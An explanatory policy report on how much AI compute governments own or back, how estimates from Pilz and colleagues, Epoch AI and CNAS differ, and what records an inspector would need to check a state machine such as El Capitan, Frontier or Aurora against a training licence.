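# Government-owned supercomputers and state-backed AI compute: how much there is, and who could check it against a training licence

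## What counts as government-owned AI compute, and what a licence check would need

Governments have owned fast computers since the first ones were built, mostly for weapons design, weather forecasting and basic science. Many of these computers now run on the same kinds of chip that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI), and a growing number of states are paying for new ones that they say are for AI. People who work on AI policy call this computing power "compute". Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) surveyed some 500 large systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that private companies own most of it. The states' share includes the machines of the US national laboratories, JUPITER in Germany, Isambard-AI in Britain, several state-company projects in the Gulf, and China's national supercomputing centres.

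Ownership matters because of a proposal known as the training licence. Training a model is a very long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a body of data, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of chips or more. Under a licensing scheme, nobody could start a run above a set size without permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for this, partly because thieves could steal a model, or staff could leak it, before its developer released it, and a licence required only at release would then come too late. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more detailed scheme, in which a developer would file an application giving the model's design, its training data and the precise number of arithmetic operations planned, and the regulator would decide on that document alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends the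 idea internationally. It pairs national rules with institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy, and would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train the riskiest systems.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, are often proposed as the ones to notice unlicensed training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies already identify their customers, count their chip-hours for billing, and can cut them off. They could therefore refuse to serve a developer without a licence, a step that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also describes. But when a state trains a model on its own machine, no cloud company is involved. Heim and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem and insisted that a company must not escape the rules by labelling its use of its own chips "internal". A company that reports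 on itself still reports to a government, however. If the government owns the machine, one public office reports to another, and the other parties to a treaty would have little reason to rely on the report.

Treaty drafters seem to have relied less on cloud providers than writers on domestic regulation have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two include customer checks by compute providers, while four include approval by an authority before training, seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. For a state's own machine, inspectors and registries are most of the checks that remain, and both depend on that state's consent.

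### Who owns, runs, hosts, uses and supplies a machine

One supercomputer can belong, in different senses, to five countries. Suppose the science ministry of country A buys 10,000 AI chips and holds legal title to them. The chips are housed in country B, where electricity is cheaper. A company from country C runs the machine under contract. A research institute from country D trains a language model using its allocation, the share of the machine's hours that a committee granted to its project. A company in country E designed the chips, and that country's government attached conditions to their export.

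The ministry is the legal owner and can sell the machine or change its purpose. The contractor is the operator and holds the daily records. Country B is the host, and its police can enter the building. The institute is the user and knows what it trained. The chip supplier has none of these roles, but its government can withhold the next shipment. An inspector with only the ministry's consent might find that the records are on a server in country C and that the guards take orders from country B.

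*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, distinguishes two grounds on which a state may claim legal jurisdiction: territory, which covers what happens on its soil, and nationality, which covers its citizens and companies even abroad. A government can therefore have a legal claim over a data centre abroad if one of its companies operates it. Some states, including China, legally require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. According to the review, a claim of jurisdiction does not by itself give a state control over the machine.

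*Government-owned compute* means machines whose legal owner is a government, a public laboratory, a public university or an intergovernmental body. *State-backed compute* is a wider term for machines that a government funds, orders or holds through a state company or wealth fund, whoever the legal owner is. A laboratory's supercomputer that a ministry paid for fits both terms, while a data centre that a wealth fund's subsidiary owns fits only the wider one. The difference matters for a licence check because a state company that sells chip-hours to outsiders has customers and invoices, so some of the cloud check could still work there.

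Projects marketed as "sovereign AI" are not necessarily government-owned. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, uses the term for projects that non-US governments support, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that companies appear to own most of them. Epoch AI's own "China" ownership category covers chips sold to companies based there and does not mean that the Chinese government owns them.

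### Why the TOP500 is a poor guide to AI

The best-known ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500, which appears every June and November. It ranks machines by their performance on Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that measures a kind of arithmetic AI hardly uses.

A computer stores each decimal number in a fixed number of bits. Sixty-four bits give about sixteen significant digits, sixteen bits give two or three, and eight bits give about one. Simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*), whereas machine learning works well at 32 bits and increasingly at fewer. Chip designers have prioritised the more lucrative AI market. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are slower at 64-bit arithmetic than its earlier Hopper chips, so a newer chip can be much better for AI and worse at the 64-bit Linpack benchmark.

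Linpack measures how long a machine takes to solve *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, using 64-bit numbers throughout. The score is the standard operation count for that problem, about ⅔*n*³, divided by the time. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, sets the same kind of problem but lets the machine do most of the work in low-precision arithmetic, with a minimum of 16 bits. In this step the machine splits the table of coefficients into two simpler ones and gets a rough solution. A second procedure then refines that solution in 64-bit arithmetic until it passes Linpack's accuracy test. HPL-MxP scores use the same operation count as Linpack, so a machine with fast low-precision circuits finishes sooner and scores higher.

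The June 2026 results in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) show how much the two scores can differ. One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Machine | Linpack (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora, US | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

LineShine leads on Linpack and comes fourth on HPL-MxP. It uses only general-purpose processors, without the accelerators (chips with dedicated circuits for fast low-precision arithmetic) that the American machines have. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the Linpack top ten in its November edition.

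HPL-MxP comes closer to AI work but is still a rough guide. Lockwood objects in *HPL MxP* that the low-precision phase takes nearly all the time on very large problems, so the benchmark in effect measures the speed of the chips' low-precision circuits. The test problem also requires less communication between processors than Linpack's, while a long training run depends heavily on it. 8-bit entries began to appear in late 2025 and distorted the ranking, so the organisers set a 16-bit minimum. The scores therefore leave out the 8-bit speed that newer chips offer for training. That omission can be large. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the November list in fourteenth place, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* reports speeds of 0.317 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits and 20 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, a ratio of about 63.

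Missing machines also distort the TOP500 ranking. Entry is voluntary, and most large cloud companies do not enter their AI machines (The Express Tribune, 2026). In March 2025, when El Capitan headed the TOP500, Pilz and colleagues judged xAI's Colossus to be the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world.

### Counting chips and counting operations

Comparing AI machines requires another unit, the *H100-equivalent*, based on the H100, an Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI training in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. If the chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by that same H100 figure. "Dense" matters because manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high that holds only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.

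A chip with a dense 8-bit peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 of them count as 25,000. An older chip that has no 8-bit mode and reaches 4 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits counts as 0.2. This undercounts the older chip for runs in 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 reaches only about 10¹⁵ and the older chip would be worth 0.4. The unit also leaves out memory and the network between chips, so two machines with equal totals may differ a good deal in how well they train a large model. For scale, the two largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, both company sites, total about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*.

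H100-equivalents describe a machine. A licence would apply to a run, and the size of a run is its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s is a speed. The formula is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves in practice. It is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

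Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. The run uses 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips and the dates must assume 8-bit arithmetic and perfect utilisation to be safe. That gives a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much. A common threshold for extra scrutiny, 10²⁶ FLOP, falls between the two figures, so the inspector could not clear this run without knowing more about how the chips were used.

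### What a checker must see

A licence check would need a record for each term in the formula. The licence also requires a name and some assurance that nothing is missing.

1. The chip inventory gives the number of chips and their peak speed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspection and continuous monitoring confirm the count and type, and sites too small for a large run can then drop out of further checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds a unique identifier on every chip and a search for signs of tampering.

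2. Job logs give the time, and how many chips each job occupied. They have to cover months, because a user can approach a threshold by small steps. The scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) has warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the limit.

3. Power and network records help to estimate utilisation and to tell training apart from other work, such as a simulation or the everyday running of a finished model. Heim and colleagues report that cloud companies already collect them to keep their equipment healthy. A user could disguise a training run in these records, though probably at some cost in speed.

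4. The identity of the user links a job to a licence. The name on the account may not be enough, and Heim and colleagues point to the banks' practice of tracing who ultimately controls a customer.

5. Proof of completeness shows that the other records cover every chip and every job.

A cloud company already has most of the first four. Heim and colleagues consider billing data on chips and hours highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. That judgement assumes that the customer and the record keeper are different parties. An operator that answers to the same ministry as the user could leave a job out of the log, and the remaining entries would look normal.

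So the fifth item matters most for a state machine, and it is also the hardest to supply. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the fullest design for it. Software built into each chip would log limited information about the chip's activity, and the hardware would attest that the software is genuine. Inspectors would then read the logs of a sample of chips, and the sample can be small. If 500 of 10,000 chips were used for a secret run and inspectors picked 100 at random, the chance of missing all 500 would be about 0.6 per cent. Inspectors can sample only the chips on their list, so the design also requires governments to track chips from the factory onwards to prevent owners from understating the total.

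That tracking comes too late for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. They report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Small sites matter more as engineers get better at spreading large training runs over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this progress as the core difficulty with excluding small clusters.

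*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building the limit into the chip itself. Each chip could perform a fixed number of operations before it needed a new licence, whoever owned the facility. Manufacturers would have to design this into future chips, probably under legal compulsion. A checker would have to work from the operator's records for the machines that states run today.

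## Published estimates of how much AI compute states own

There seems to be no official count of the AI chips that states own, either worldwide or for the countries that own most of them. Researchers have produced three partial substitutes. Pilz and colleagues searched for individual machines and looked up their owners, Epoch AI traced chips from the manufacturers' sales figures, and a Washington think tank listed the projects that governments back. Their answers differ partly because the data are incomplete and partly because each group defines "the state" differently.

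### Searching for machines

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset mainly from web searches. They ran queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and added year-by-year searches for individual countries. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of any machines they mentioned, and the researchers checked the candidates by hand. TOP500 entries usually list accelerator cores instead of chips, so the researchers divided the cores by the number in one chip. After dropping planned machines, probable duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 470 systems to sort by owner.

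The dataset includes only machines that had chips suited to AI training on a single campus and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI machine when they entered service. By March 2025 that minimum was about 2,000 H100-equivalents, more than many university and regional centres have. Sunway OceanLight, a state machine in China, uses more than 100,000 processors that mainly do general-purpose work. The researchers were unsure whether to call these AI chips, a doubt that would also apply to LineShine's processors. They included Sunway OceanLight because its processors can do 16-bit arithmetic and it was among the ten most powerful machines of its time.

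The researchers called a machine "public" if a government entity or a university owned it, and "private" if a company did. A third label, "public/private", covered machines with both public and private owners, and private projects that got more than 25 per cent of their funding from a government. The public category is close to government-owned compute, but it includes private universities and leaves out much state-backed compute. In the updated version of the dataset, Epoch AI applies the "public/private" label to the planned machines of HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, the planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a planned one-gigawatt campus in France. None of these counted towards the 2025 shares because they were not yet running. If they are built at the planned size, the public/private group could overtake the public one.

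On this classification, the public share of total performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in early 2025. The private share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80, and mixed machines made up the small remainder. Public compute kept growing, but the performance of the leading public machines rose 1.9-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. By March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Much of the difference is due to budgets. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve millions of users.

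Those growth rates describe only the biggest machines. For all machines together, Epoch AI gives growth of 1.8-fold a year for the public sector and 2.7-fold for the private. These rates roughly reproduce the fall in the public share. In 2019 the ratio of public to private compute was about 60 to 40, or 1.5, and each year of growth at these rates multiplies it by 1.8/2.7, or two-thirds. After six years the ratio would be 1.5 × (2/3)⁶, or about 0.13, a public share of roughly 12 per cent. Extrapolating at the same rates from the measured 15 per cent would give about 9 per cent in late 2026, though one very large state machine could make that projection wrong.

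### What the search missed

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on outside estimates of chip production and company holdings. The dataset included between 20 and 37 per cent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made, but less than 4 per cent of the chips that Google designs for itself. It included 43 per cent of Meta's reported H100s and none of Apple's. With gaps this large, adding a single big machine can shift the shares noticeably.

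Gaps in the data probably make the public share look too high. Governments usually announce their supercomputers and often submit them to the TOP500, while companies may prefer to hide theirs from competitors. Most of the missing compute is therefore likely private, and the researchers think their data may understate the shift towards companies.

The public share of world AI compute in early 2025 was between about 2 and 15 per cent, provided that the private share of the compute missing from the dataset was at least as high as in the dataset. The upper figure is the public share of the dataset, which covers 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. The lower figure assumes that the search found every public machine in the world, in which case those machines would make up 1.5 to 3 per cent of the world total. That is the extreme case, and the search surely missed some public machines.

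Secret state machines could break that condition. A military or intelligence agency has little reason to publicise a cluster, and a web search would not find one that nobody had written about. China is the hardest case because announcements there often leave out the type and number of chips, or give one total for several sites. The researchers still think they captured 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese performance, about the same fraction as elsewhere, but they withheld their method for finding Chinese machines. After earlier reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages were redacted or replaced with malware. Anyone checking a state's declarations against public sources would also risk losing those sources after using them.

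### Tracing chips from sales

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset of who owns AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. For most of these manufacturers, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each one sold and then divides the total among buyers, so these estimates do not depend on owners announcing their machines.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. The company does not publish how much each customer buys, but it has said that its five largest cloud and technology customers bring in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that share among them using financial analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in about 88 per cent of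 that total, so Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of data-centre revenue. Very large buyers also pay perhaps 5 to 10 per cent less per chip, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by a few per cent. It assigns Google and Amazon all the chips they design for themselves, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

Epoch AI finds by this method that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. These are shares of all the chips in the dataset, not just those sold in each quarter. Epoch AI's newsletter gives lower figures from the same data, about two-thirds and about 60 per cent, so the increase is more certain than the exact shares.

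Epoch AI's dataset has no category for governments. It places the US national laboratories under "Other", along with smaller cloud companies and ordinary firms that buy their own chips. It assigns ownership without strict legal criteria and counts rented chips as the cloud company's. If a ministry rented 5,000 chips from Microsoft, they would appear only in Microsoft's total.

The figures still allow a rough ceiling for governments:

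- Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a quarter of the world total. The total at the end of 2025 was therefore about 20 million.
- The five large American companies have 71 per cent of it and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent.
- Epoch AI estimates 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI and about 850,000 for CoreWeave, the largest of the specialised AI cloud companies. Together they have about 7 per cent.

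That leaves 17 per cent, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. This remainder includes every government-owned machine outside China that uses these makers' chips. It also includes the chips of dozens of smaller cloud companies, which Epoch AI thinks may own most of the leftover Nvidia chips, and probably the chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Governments outside China can therefore hardly own more than a few per cent of the total. This agrees with the lower half of the range from the machine search, although the two estimates are for different dates and neither would reveal a well-hidden state cluster.

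Some state-owned supercomputers are missing from the sales data. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, uses Intel accelerators, which the dataset does not cover, and LineShine has no accelerators. Timing causes a smaller overcount. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the chips, often to a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months may pass before the chips run in a data centre.

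### Two figures that look like state shares

Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI" made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. Most of the owners of these chips are companies, so the figure does not measure the share of new chips that went to states. Epoch AI thinks that many of the owners are cloud companies based outside the United States. Nvidia has said that demand comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. The figure covers one manufacturer's sales in one year, so it is not comparable with the 71 per cent, which covers all the compute that five companies have accumulated.

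Readers could similarly misread the 5 per cent for China. It covers all purchases in mainland China through official channels, so it doesn't show how much the state owns. If a provincial computing centre bought 10,000 Huawei chips, the total would include them without distinguishing them from an internet company's. The figure also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which are counted under the foreign cloud companies that own them.

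In September 2026 Epoch AI added a dataset on who uses AI compute, rather than who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading AI developers, including OpenAI. The data can help show how much of the cloud companies' hardware their customers use, but it is little help in estimating how much compute governments have.

### Listing government projects

The third source is an index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The August 2026 update of CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 185 projects. A companion article, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), gives 184, in 67 countries. The index's first edition, published in April, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign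 AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's compilers.

The method paper, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), counts a project only if it has both a documented government act, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a material contribution. The contribution can be public money, land, a tax credit or an investment by a state company or wealth fund. Speeches and press releases about "strategic partnerships" are not enough. The project must also have the stated aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a national asset. For infrastructure with a published budget, the public contribution must be at least $2 million, and the hardware must be in the country or its region. Facilities that existed before December 2022 count only if they have since had new investment or an upgrade for AI.

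These rules cover state-backed compute, with little regard to who legally owns it. They even include programmes that subsidise domestic users' access to machines that a commercial vendor runs. They exclude the two countries with most of the world's AI compute, so El Capitan and LineShine are both absent.

The number of projects is a poor guide to the amount of hardware. Only 59 per cent of the projects involve infrastructure, and the others develop models or collect data. A project enters the index when a government formally commits to it, which can be well before anyone orders chips. The projects with existing machines vary widely in size. Adastra2, an addition to a French national supercomputer, has 112 AMD accelerators. Helios, in Kraków, has 464 Nvidia chips, while a government cloud in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.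 A machine the size of Adastra2 or Helios that started up in March 2025 would have been too small for Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

### Money announced and machines built

CNAS's index also adds up the money that governments and their partners have disclosed. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the total, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars.

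The UAE and Japan do not necessarily have two-thirds of the state-backed chips outside the United States and China. The totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish them. CNAS warns against reading the totals as deployed capital. National figures may also use different accounting methods and cover different numbers of years, and some projects may never be built.

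Even a firm budget is a poor guide to the number of chips. The entry for the Abu Dhabi cloud lists a budget of $3.54 billion and the 4,000-odd Blackwell chips mentioned above. In its ownership estimates, Epoch AI assumes a large buyer pays at least $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, so 4,000 of them would cost around $120 million to $160 million, less than 5 per cent of the budget. The rest may pay for software, services, buildings or later purchases, but the entry has no breakdown. The entry for Helios, by contrast, lists no budget, so the machine adds nothing to Poland's disclosed total even though it has been running since 2024.

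The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), published by an investment firm, separates deployed Nvidia chips from those still being installed or only announced. However, it assigns chips to a single "owner/operator", a label that cannot identify both parties when a ministry owns a machine and a contractor runs it.

### Why the estimates cannot be added together

The main differences are these:

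| | Pilz and colleagues | Epoch AI, chip owners | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Performance of running machines | Chips sold, in H100-equivalents | Projects and disclosed money |
| Latest data | March 2025 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
| What counts as the state | A government entity or university | No such category | Any material government support |
| United States and China | Included | Included | Excluded |

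Adding the results would count some machines twice and others not at all. El Capitan is a public machine in the first dataset, and its AMD chips belong in the unlisted remainder of the second. Germany's JUPITER started up too late for the first, but its Nvidia chips belong in that same remainder, and it has an entry in the CNAS index. The units also have no fixed conversion. Converting the CNAS totals into chips would require the stage of each project, the share of its budget spent on hardware, and the price of that hardware. Converting the Epoch AI remainder into a government share would require a list of buyers that Nvidia does not publish. A better estimate has to list each machine with its owner and chip count.

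The three sources differ in how they treat state-funded computing that a company holds, as a South Korean example shows. South Korea's science ministry funds a programme to develop Korean AI models, and a consortium led by SK Telecom, a private telephone company, used it to build a language model called A.X K1. According to CNAS's index, training ran for about 73 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, later 1,536, which SK Telecom bought itself. CNAS lists this as a government-backed model project, with the ministry as a lead sponsor. In the Epoch AI data, the chips would be part of the unlisted remainder. Pilz and colleagues would have left out a cluster of that size as too small, and would have counted a larger one as private unless the government had paid for more than a quarter of it.

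An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the run's 1,536 H200s could have performed at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 73 days of 8-bit arithmetic, a fifth of the 10²⁶ licensing threshold. If the programme ever paid for a run large enough to need a licence, the ministry could produce the grant agreement, but SK Telecom would presumably hold the chip inventory and job logs. An inspector would then be dealing with a company that is subject to Korean law and has commercial secrets, which is closer to the cloud case than to a national laboratory.

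Japan has a larger budget, but it is also unclear how much of the compute it funds belongs to the state. CNAS gives the Cloud Program of the economy ministry, METI, as an example of an infrastructure project, and such a project can qualify through a subsidy while a company owns the hardware. Japan's place near the top of the spending table therefore does not show how many chips the state owns and could open to inspection on its own authority. An inspector would have to read the subsidy contracts to find out who took ownership of the machines and whether the ministry kept any right to see the records.

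## El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora: machines the US government owns outright

Ownership is much clearer at the US national laboratories than in the subsidised projects of Japan or South Korea. The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, the three highest-ranked American machines on the TOP500, and private contractors run them on its behalf.

| | El Capitan | Frontier | Aurora |
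|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 place, November 2026 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Laboratory | Lawrence Livermore, California | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Argonne, Illinois |
| Energy Department office | National Nuclear Security Administration | Office of Science | Office of Science |
| Operating contractor | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | UT-Battelle, LLC | UChicago Argonne, LLC |
| Accelerators | 46,080 AMD MI300A | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max |
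| Power (megawatts) | 29.7 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| Main purpose | Nuclear weapons | Open science | Open science |

The power figures are from TOP500, which lists them beside the Linpack scores. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts. Each machine draws more than twice that, so an inspector could easily locate them. Power is a poor guide to speed, though. Aurora draws about 30 per cent more power than El Capitan but scores 44 per cent lower on Linpack.

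### Counting the chips

Published chip counts differ even for these well-documented machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan*, a web page for the machine's users, lists 46,080 chips in 11,520 nodes, the small computers that make up a supercomputer. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 44,544 chips in 87 cabinets for the machine that entered the TOP500 in November 2024. The laboratory now lists 90 cabinets. With 128 four-chip nodes in each, the three extra cabinets account exactly for the difference of 1,536 chips.

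The core count in the TOP500 entry gives a third figure. Each MI300A has 24 general-purpose cores and 228 accelerator units, or 252 in all, so the 11,340,000 listed cores correspond to exactly 45,000 chips. The ranked score therefore probably comes from a run that left some nodes out.

Frontier grew in a similar way. Abraham's *Frontier Architecture Overview* (2024) lists 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets, while the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 nodes in 77. At four chips per node, that is an increase from 37,632 chips to 39,424. For Aurora, Argonne National Laboratory's *Aurora* (2024) and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's later *Aurora Machine Overview* both list 63,744 accelerators, six in each of 10,624 nodes.

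None of this suggests concealment, but the differences are large enough to matter to an inspector. Two honest counts of El Capitan differ by 1,536 chips, as many as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. Each of Frontier's MI250X chips consists of two processors that software treats as separate GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual name for such accelerators), so a laboratory could truthfully declare either 39,424 or 78,848. A treaty would have to define the unit, the date of the count, and whether spare and test nodes are included.

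Peak speed, the next term in the training-compute formula, is also uncertain. Livermore's comparison of its machines gives El Capitan a 16-bit peak of 18.2 exaFLOP/s, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, but AMD's dense figure for that chip, the MI300A, is about 9.8 × 10¹⁴. An inspector who wanted a safe upper limit on training compute would have to use AMD's figure, which gives a limit about two and a half times as high as Livermore's for the same number of days.

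### A government owner and a contractor operator

The Energy Department usually owns its sites and equipment and hires a contractor to run them, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. The department sets the mission and pays for the work, and the contractor employs the scientists, engineers and system administrators. These contractors differ from ordinary technology companies, which have other customers. UT-Battelle is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, and UChicago Argonne belongs to the University of Chicago. If the contractor changes when a contract ends, the machine stays where it is.

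An inspector would have little trouble finding out whom to ask about El Capitan. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), which describes how Livermore prepared the machine for use, names the contractor in its opening pages and gives the number of its contract with the Department of Energy.

If an inspector asked for six months of El Capitan's job logs, the contractor's staff could produce them, because they run Flux, the scheduling software that assigns jobs to nodes. But they could not decide to hand the logs over. The department's standard clause for laboratory contracts makes most records that a contractor creates in its work government property, and on a classified machine the staff would commit a crime by showing them to someone without clearance. Permission would have to come from the department, and for El Capitan from the National Nuclear Security Administration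 (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. If the department agreed, it could instruct the contractor to cooperate, so the contractor probably could not veto the request.

The contractor adds little independence either, because it depends on the department for nearly all its income. Its confirmation of a government declaration would give a foreign inspector little assurance. The companies that supplied the hardware could better provide a second count. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* notes that all three machines use platforms and networks from HPE, an American computer manufacturer. HPE also has many other customers and keeps ordinary sales records. Its own staff installed the compute blades (the trays that hold the nodes) at Livermore in the spring of 2024. HPE's delivery records could confirm how many chips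 arrived, but not what anyone did with them afterwards.

### El Capitan on a classified network

El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and the NNSA's three weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) now use computer models to judge whether ageing warheads remain safe and reliable. Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025), a local news report on the machine's dedication, describes El Capitan as a shared resource for all three.

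The machine spent its first months on an unclassified network. According to LeGendre and Bertsch, administrators got early access in June 2024, the first users followed, and the laboratory formally accepted the machine in October. It moved to the classified network in March 2025. Before the move, staff had to show that at least three unclassified programs ran properly. The three they highlighted all simulate how fluids flow and mix, one of them in a virtual wind tunnel that used 4,096 nodes. AI was a small part of the acceptance tests. Of the 14 benchmarks listed, one trains neural networks and another analyses large data sets. Nearly all the others are simulations in physics, chemistry or climate science, or tests of basic functions.

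El Capitan's move to classified use shows how quickly outsiders can lose sight of a government machine. LeGendre and Bertsch published a chart of the number of jobs El Capitan ran, sorted by size, from 1 January to 16 March 2025. A licence check could start from this kind of summary, but the chart ends when the machine became classified. The laboratory presumably still collects the same data, since Flux needs it to work.

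The rules for using the machine are still public. An ordinary job may use up to 4,150 nodes, or 16,600 chips, for at most 24 hours. Users who need more nodes must request dedicated time on a special form. Users get time through the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which funds the machine and adopted a simplified application process for it.

Training a large model takes much longer than a day, but the limit would not prevent a long run, because developers routinely save a model's state and resume from it. A 90-day run could appear in the log as 90 separate jobs. The inspector would need project names or saved files to link the jobs that worked on the same model and add them up. On El Capitan, those names and files could be secret.

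Livermore's unclassified companion machine, Tuolumne, has the same design as El Capitan and a tenth of the chips (4,608). It serves open science, and its users don't need a security clearance. Livermore does not ask them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but in *Using El Capitan Systems* it asks anyone using unreleased software to submit results for review before publishing them. A third machine of the same design, rzAdams, has 512 chips and sits on a network with intermediate restrictions.

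Tuolumne could be useful for designing a licence check because it has the same chips, network and scheduler as El Capitan. Inspectors and laboratory staff could rehearse a check there and learn what they can infer about a job from its logs. They could test, for example, whether they can tell a weapons-type simulation from the training of a language model using power readings alone. If they can, the NNSA might be able to offer power readings from El Capitan instead of file names and program code. But detailed readings might also reveal something about a weapons calculation, and the agency would surely want to rule that out first.

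### How outsiders get time on Frontier and Aurora

Frontier and Aurora have no such secrecy. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes Frontier as a machine for large-scale modelling, simulation and AI. Argonne's computing facility planned Aurora from the start for simulation, data science and machine learning together. Argonne lists aircraft design, cosmology, climate and new materials among its uses. Scientists from universities, companies and other laboratories can apply to use both machines.

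As of 2025, a yearly competition called INCITE distributed about 60 per cent of the hours on the two machines. The Energy Department distributes part of the remainder through a second competition aimed at its own priorities, and each laboratory's director can award the rest, often to newcomers who want to test their programs. Applicants to INCITE state their scientific question, their software, and how many node-hours they want (a node-hour is one node used for one hour). Scientific reviewers then judge how important the question is, and computing specialists judge whether the program can use thousands of nodes efficiently.

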